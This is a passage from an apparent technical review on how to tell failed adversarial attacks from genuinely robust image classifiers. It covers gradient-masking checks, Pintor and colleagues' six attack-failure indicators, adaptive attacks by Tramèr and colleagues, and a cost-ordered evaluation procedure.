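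Al-Najjar and Jelasity used targeted APGD to attack what appears to be the same MeanSparse network, reducing its accuracy to 44.51%. A better loss and several wrong classes as targets had worked well on the original WideResNet, but here the attack also needed a better gradient. On the other three CIFAR-100 entries where an attack has beaten AutoAttack, it did so by at most 0.11 points.

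## How to tell a failed attack from a robust model

A failed search doesn't by itself prove that a model is robust, so researchers look for results that a working attack couldn't produce. Such a result shows that something is wrong with the evaluation. Finding none is much weaker evidence that the evaluation is sound, because attacks can fail without any of the usual signs.

### Four common checks

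With a large enough budget, accuracy should fall to zero. At ε = 1 the box contains every possible image, so no image is robust unless the network gives everything the same label. At ε = 0.5 every image's box contains the same uniformly grey picture, because every pixel value between 0 and 1 lies within 0.5 of mid-grey. The network gives that picture one label, so every test image from another class is vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are equally common, robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 can't exceed 10%.

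The designers of a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, and took the fall in accuracy as ε grew as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, drew the opposite conclusion because accuracy never reached zero. They removed sigmoid, logarithm and softmax operations that made the gradients numerically unstable, switched to a logit loss and attacked each wrong class five times. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to under 5%.

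An attack can pass this check and still do badly at the normal perturbation budget. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) repeated the original evaluation of a defence that randomly transforms each image. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack succeeded on all ten images they tried. At the normal budget, the model kept 32% accuracy against this attack and 0% against a repaired version.

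PGD should also do at least as much damage as FGSM, since it searches the same box with more gradients. If FGSM wins, PGD's steps may be too short, as in the network-traffic experiment described earlier, or small steps may be following a misleading gradient. But PGD can beat FGSM and still be far too weak. This happened with *ensemble diversity*, a defence that trains several networks together and rewards them for disagreeing about the wrong classes. FGSM did worse than PGD, as it should, and the designers reported 48% accuracy at ε = 0.01. Tramèr and colleagues then strengthened the attack in stages:

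| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| original settings, 10 steps | 48% |
| steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| three runs per image | 7% |
| a different kind of attack on the survivors | 5% |
| several runs of that attack | 0% |

The table also shows the limits of a third check, which is whether extra steps and restarts eventually stop helping. Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so an evaluator who varied only the number of steps would have settled on 10%. The Brendel & Bethge attack, which broke the remaining images, starts from a misclassified image far from the original and moves towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong labels.

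Finally, an attack without gradients shouldn't beat one that has accurate gradients. When Square Attack did better on the unstable TRADES networks, it showed that they were masking their gradients. Adversarial examples transferred from another network are a weaker test. The designers of k-winners-take-all made theirs on an independently trained copy of their network, which they called the strongest black-box attack. But two such copies can differ greatly internally, and Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks usually can't disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%.

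The designers had claimed 13.1% accuracy under attack for an ordinary network with k-winners-take-all and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. Tramèr and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16% by averaging the gradients at 20,000 random points in each step.

### Why BIM, PGD and momentum attacks fail together

The ensemble-diversity evaluation's long list of attacks made it look more thorough than it was. BIM, PGD and the momentum attack on that list all take small signed steps inside the same box, usually with the same loss. A saturated loss, a missing derivative or too few steps will usually stop all three, so if one fails, the failure of the other two adds little evidence of robustness.

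Tramèr and colleagues also noticed that BIM tended to do more damage than PGD, which is odd because the attacks differ only in where they start. This may be because each attack took only ten steps of ε/10. That is just enough to move a coordinate from its original value to either edge of the allowed range, but after a uniformly random start, about half the coordinates are too far from the edge the attack pushes them toward. The result still depended on the starting point when the attack ended, which suggests that the search hadn't converged. In the earlier seven-step comparison on an adversarially trained network, the choice of start made almost no difference.

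### Six indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues turned checks like these into six automatic tests, each with a suggested repair:

| Indicator | When it fires | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| unavailable gradients | the input gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | substitute a usable derivative |
| unstable predictions | the loss varies by at least 10% very close to the image | average over many nearby points or random draws |
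| silent success | the attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image with the right label | keep the best image |
| incomplete optimisation | the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the progress | take more steps or larger ones |
| transfer failure | the attack fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | attack the full defence |
| unconstrained failure | the attack fails even with no budget limit | change the loss |

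Two of these require a calculation. For unstable predictions, the program measures the loss L₀ at the image and L₁, …, L₁₀₀ at random points within a distance of about 0.001. The indicator fires if

V = min(average of |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, 1)

is at least 0.1. For incomplete optimisation, let Bₖ be the best loss found by step k of an n-step attack. The program computes

D = |Bₙ − Bₙ₋₁₀| / (highest B − lowest B)

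and fires if D is at least 0.01. If the best loss rises from 0.2 to 1.2 during a run, and 0.05 of that rise comes in the last ten steps, D is 0.05 and the attack needs more steps.

Neither number is informative by itself. On a distilled network the gradient is zero, so the loss never changes and D is reported as 0, the same value as for a perfectly converged attack. In a ten-step run, the last ten steps are the whole run, so D equals 1 whenever the loss has improved at all, even if the attack converged after three steps.

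Pintor and colleagues first check the gradients and the stability of the loss on ten images, because a full attack is a waste of time if either is faulty. They then run the attack and look for silent successes, incomplete runs and transfer failures. After each repair, they rerun the attack on the affected images. If they find no problem and the attack still fails, they remove the limit on perturbation size for ten images.

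They applied this procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. Two of the seven, "turning a weakness into a strength" and deep neural rejection, try to detect and reject adversarial inputs.

| Defence | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, repaired attack | Main indicators on the original attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| defensive distillation | 95% | 1% | unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure |
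| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 9% | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| random input transformations | 32% | 0% | unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation |
| ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
| turning a weakness into a strength | 77% | 1% | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |
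| JPEG compression | 74% | 1% | transfer failure |
| deep neural rejection | 75% | 3% | incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure |

None of the indicators flagged a failure on two controls, an ordinary network with 0% accuracy under PGD and an adversarially trained one with 48%. The indicators can therefore separate badly failed attacks from reasonable ones. But most of the defences were easy cases because other researchers had already broken them. Deep neural rejection is better evidence because several of the indicators' developers had designed it and nobody had previously found its evaluation to be wrong.

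Silent success, where an attack finds an adversarial example and then discards it, is the easiest failure to repair. It happened for 23% of the images in the attack on k-winners-take-all. Pintor and colleagues traced it to PGD implementations that return the last image instead of the best one, and found the error in four widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks.

Switching to APGD wouldn't have been enough, because its results also depended on the loss. On the distilled network, APGD left 99% accuracy with cross-entropy and 0% with DLR. On "turning a weakness into a strength", it left 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR.

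The indicators can also raise doubts about evaluations that are roughly right. When Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more models, all published as robust, the indicator for unconstrained failure flagged every one. Their conclusion that all six evaluations were unreliable goes too far. On one of the models, Carmon2019, the unlimited attack failed on three or four of ten images, depending on the loss. But at the usual budget, that network's robust accuracy under PGD is only about 2.5 points higher than under AutoAttack. An attack can fail far from the original image without missing many errors inside a small box around it.

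### Attacks designed for one defence

An *adaptive attack* is designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences. Almost all the defences' designers had tried adaptive attacks, but stronger ones substantially reduced the accuracy of every defence. The successful attacks used known techniques and were simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

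*Mixup inference* is a defence that blends the input with 15 other images and averages the network's outputs. Its designers reported 63.4% accuracy under an attack that ignored the defence and about 57% under their adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues were suspicious because the adaptive attack was only slightly more effective. Its code ran several weak attacks and averaged the resulting images. When Tramèr's group instead included the blending in every gradient computation, 50 steps of PGD reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The network without the defence had 42.5%, so nearly all of the apparent gain had come from the weak attack.

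Fixing the obvious fault may not be enough. One defence classified an image by finding the nearest of ten fixed points in the network's internal feature space. Its highest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which suggested saturation. Dividing the logits by a constant to correct this lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then ignored the logits and moved the image's features directly towards each wrong class's point, which lowered accuracy to less than 0.5%.

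They conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. Pintor and colleagues largely agree. Their program can detect that an attack works only on a stand-in model, but a person still has to devise a better loss or a better approximation of the defence.

### Can the attack's path reveal robustness?

Most evaluations record only where an attack ends. In the 20-step PGD runs mentioned earlier, Durgule recorded every step on three small Fashion-MNIST networks, one trained normally and two trained adversarially with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. He concluded that the shape of the loss along the path is a poor guide to robustness, and that the step at which the network first misclassifies each image is a better one.

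The main evidence is a comparison of the two adversarially trained networks. Their average loss rose in much the same way and ended at 0.388 and 0.440, yet their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%. But Durgule measured the loss curves at ε = 0.1 and those accuracies at ε = 0.2. The accuracies at both budgets were:

| Training budget | No attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
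| 0.2 | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

At ε = 0.1, the networks had similar loss curves and similar robust accuracies. After the attack, they still classified correctly 84.8% and 89.1% of the images that each had classified correctly before it. The loss curves were therefore not misleading about robustness at that budget.

Durgule also recorded the paths at ε = 0.2 but published only the curves for 0.1. The curves for 0.2 would probably have differed. At that budget, the network trained at 0.1 misclassified about 90% of the images it had previously got right. A misclassified image always has a cross-entropy of at least 0.693, so the network's average loss over all the previously correct images must have been at least about 0.62 under the attack that produced the 8.35%.

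The results for gradient direction support his conclusion better. At ε = 0.1, the cosine similarity between successive gradients at the start of the attack averaged 0.758 for one network and 0.198 for the other, although the two had similar robust accuracy. A steady gradient direction therefore doesn't reliably indicate either robustness or weakness.

The step at which the model first misclassifies each image helps diagnose the attack. If new misclassifications are still appearing in the last few steps, the attack needs more steps. This measure can't distinguish a failed attack from a robust model on its own, because the share of images the model never misclassifies is the robust accuracy for that run.

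### The checks in recent use

*Spiking networks* send pulses of 0 or 1 between their units. A unit fires when its internal potential passes a threshold, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere. Training and gradient attacks both use a substitute derivative, which in the version tested is nonzero only near the threshold. *MPD-SGR* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) added a training penalty that keeps potentials away from this region. The penalty could make the network more robust, since a unit far from its threshold is harder to switch, but it also shrinks the gradient that the attack follows.

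Jiang and colleagues ran through a list of five signs of gradient masking and marked every check as passed. PGD beat FGSM, and examples transferred from an unprotected network did less damage than direct attacks. Other results in the paper are less reassuring:

- BIM beat PGD in all four of the main results for their method. Without adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 20.55% under PGD and 16.85% under BIM. The attacks took seven steps of 0.01, barely enough to cross a box 0.063 wide.
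- As the budget grew, accuracy fell to about 10%, which they described as random guessing and counted as a pass. An untargeted attack with a large enough budget should leave almost nothing, because any wrong label will do.
- Their only tests without gradients added random noise. Noise doesn't search for an error as Square Attack does.
- The result depended on the substitute derivative. For one adversarially trained network, PGD left 28.94% accuracy with one substitute and 43.12% with another.

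The improvement may still be real, and the method also helped against transferred examples and noise. But the checks can't support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that there is no masking. Longer attacks with restarts, a substitute derivative that stays nonzero further from the threshold, and Square Attack would be much more informative.

Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*. They attacked a small simulated quantum classifier that detects false data in power-grid measurements, using both ten-step PGD and SPSA, which estimates the slope from changes in the loss after random changes to the input. For each example and budget, they kept whichever attack produced the highest loss. PGD supplied 3,198 of the 3,200 selected attacks and SPSA supplied the other two.

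This is some evidence that the gradients were useful, but SPSA may have been a weak baseline. The stated sizes of its ten updates add up to about 0.09. If those are the distances each coordinate moves, SPSA couldn't reach the edge of the box for the two largest budgets, 0.1125 and 0.15. PGD's steps added up to 2.5 times the budget.

Four further masking checks passed in all 50 combinations of model and random seed, but each used a single example and no restarts. One of them, which required the loss to rise or stay level as the budget grew, couldn't fail because the program kept the best attack from every smaller budget. Without those saved attacks, the loss met this requirement in only 35 of the 40 distinct cases, so PGD sometimes missed a better point that it had already found with a smaller budget. Friedewald and colleagues acknowledge that passing the checks isn't evidence of worst-case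 robustness.

The researchers' main finding was that the ranking of two versions of the classifier depended on which budget they held fixed, a problem that better attacks can't solve. One version has a part that shrinks the input before it reaches the quantum circuit, and the other lacks it. At equal physical budgets, the classifier detected an average of 39.5% of the false data with this part and 35.9% without it. When the researchers adjusted the budgets to equalise an upper limit on the change reaching the circuit, the version without this part scored 53.9%.

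### An evaluation procedure, ordered by cost

An evaluator can start with the checks that need little compute and run the compute-intensive attacks only on images for which no earlier attack has succeeded. The compute figures below are rough estimates for CIFAR-10.

| Step | Cost | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the attack's code and settings. Make sure it keeps any success and its steps add up to more than 2ε. | no computation | discarded adversarial examples, too little reach |
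| 2. On ten images, look for zero gradients and compare the loss at 100 nearby points. | about 100 forward passes per image | saturation, missing derivatives, randomness, a very irregular loss |
| 3. Attack the same ten images with no budget limit. | about 100 gradients per image | an attack that can't make progress |
| 4. Attack every image with cross-entropy and again with a logit loss. Compare the results with FGSM and BIM. | about 300 gradients per image | saturation, a loss that doesn't match the label, poor convergence |
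| 5. Add steps, step sizes and restarts until accuracy stops falling, with cycle detection to save time. | hundreds to thousands of gradients per survivor | an unfinished search, oscillation, poor local maxima |
| 6. Target each wrong class in turn. | about 900 gradients per survivor | an attack that follows the wrong class |
| 7. Run Square Attack and try examples from similar models. | about 5,000 forward passes per survivor | misleading gradients |
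| 8. Design an attack for the defence, and compare the result with the same model without the defence. | days of a researcher's time | masking specific to the defence |
| 9. On a small network, run a complete verifier. | seconds to hours per survivor | any adversarial example that remains |

A network with ordinary adversarial training and no unusual components may need little work at step 8, but a new defence needs that step even if it passes every earlier check. If a later step breaks many images that survived an earlier one, the evaluator should find out why and repair the earlier attack, since the same fault may have affected other results. If the model has random components, the evaluator also needs to repeat the prediction on each image that appears to fool it.
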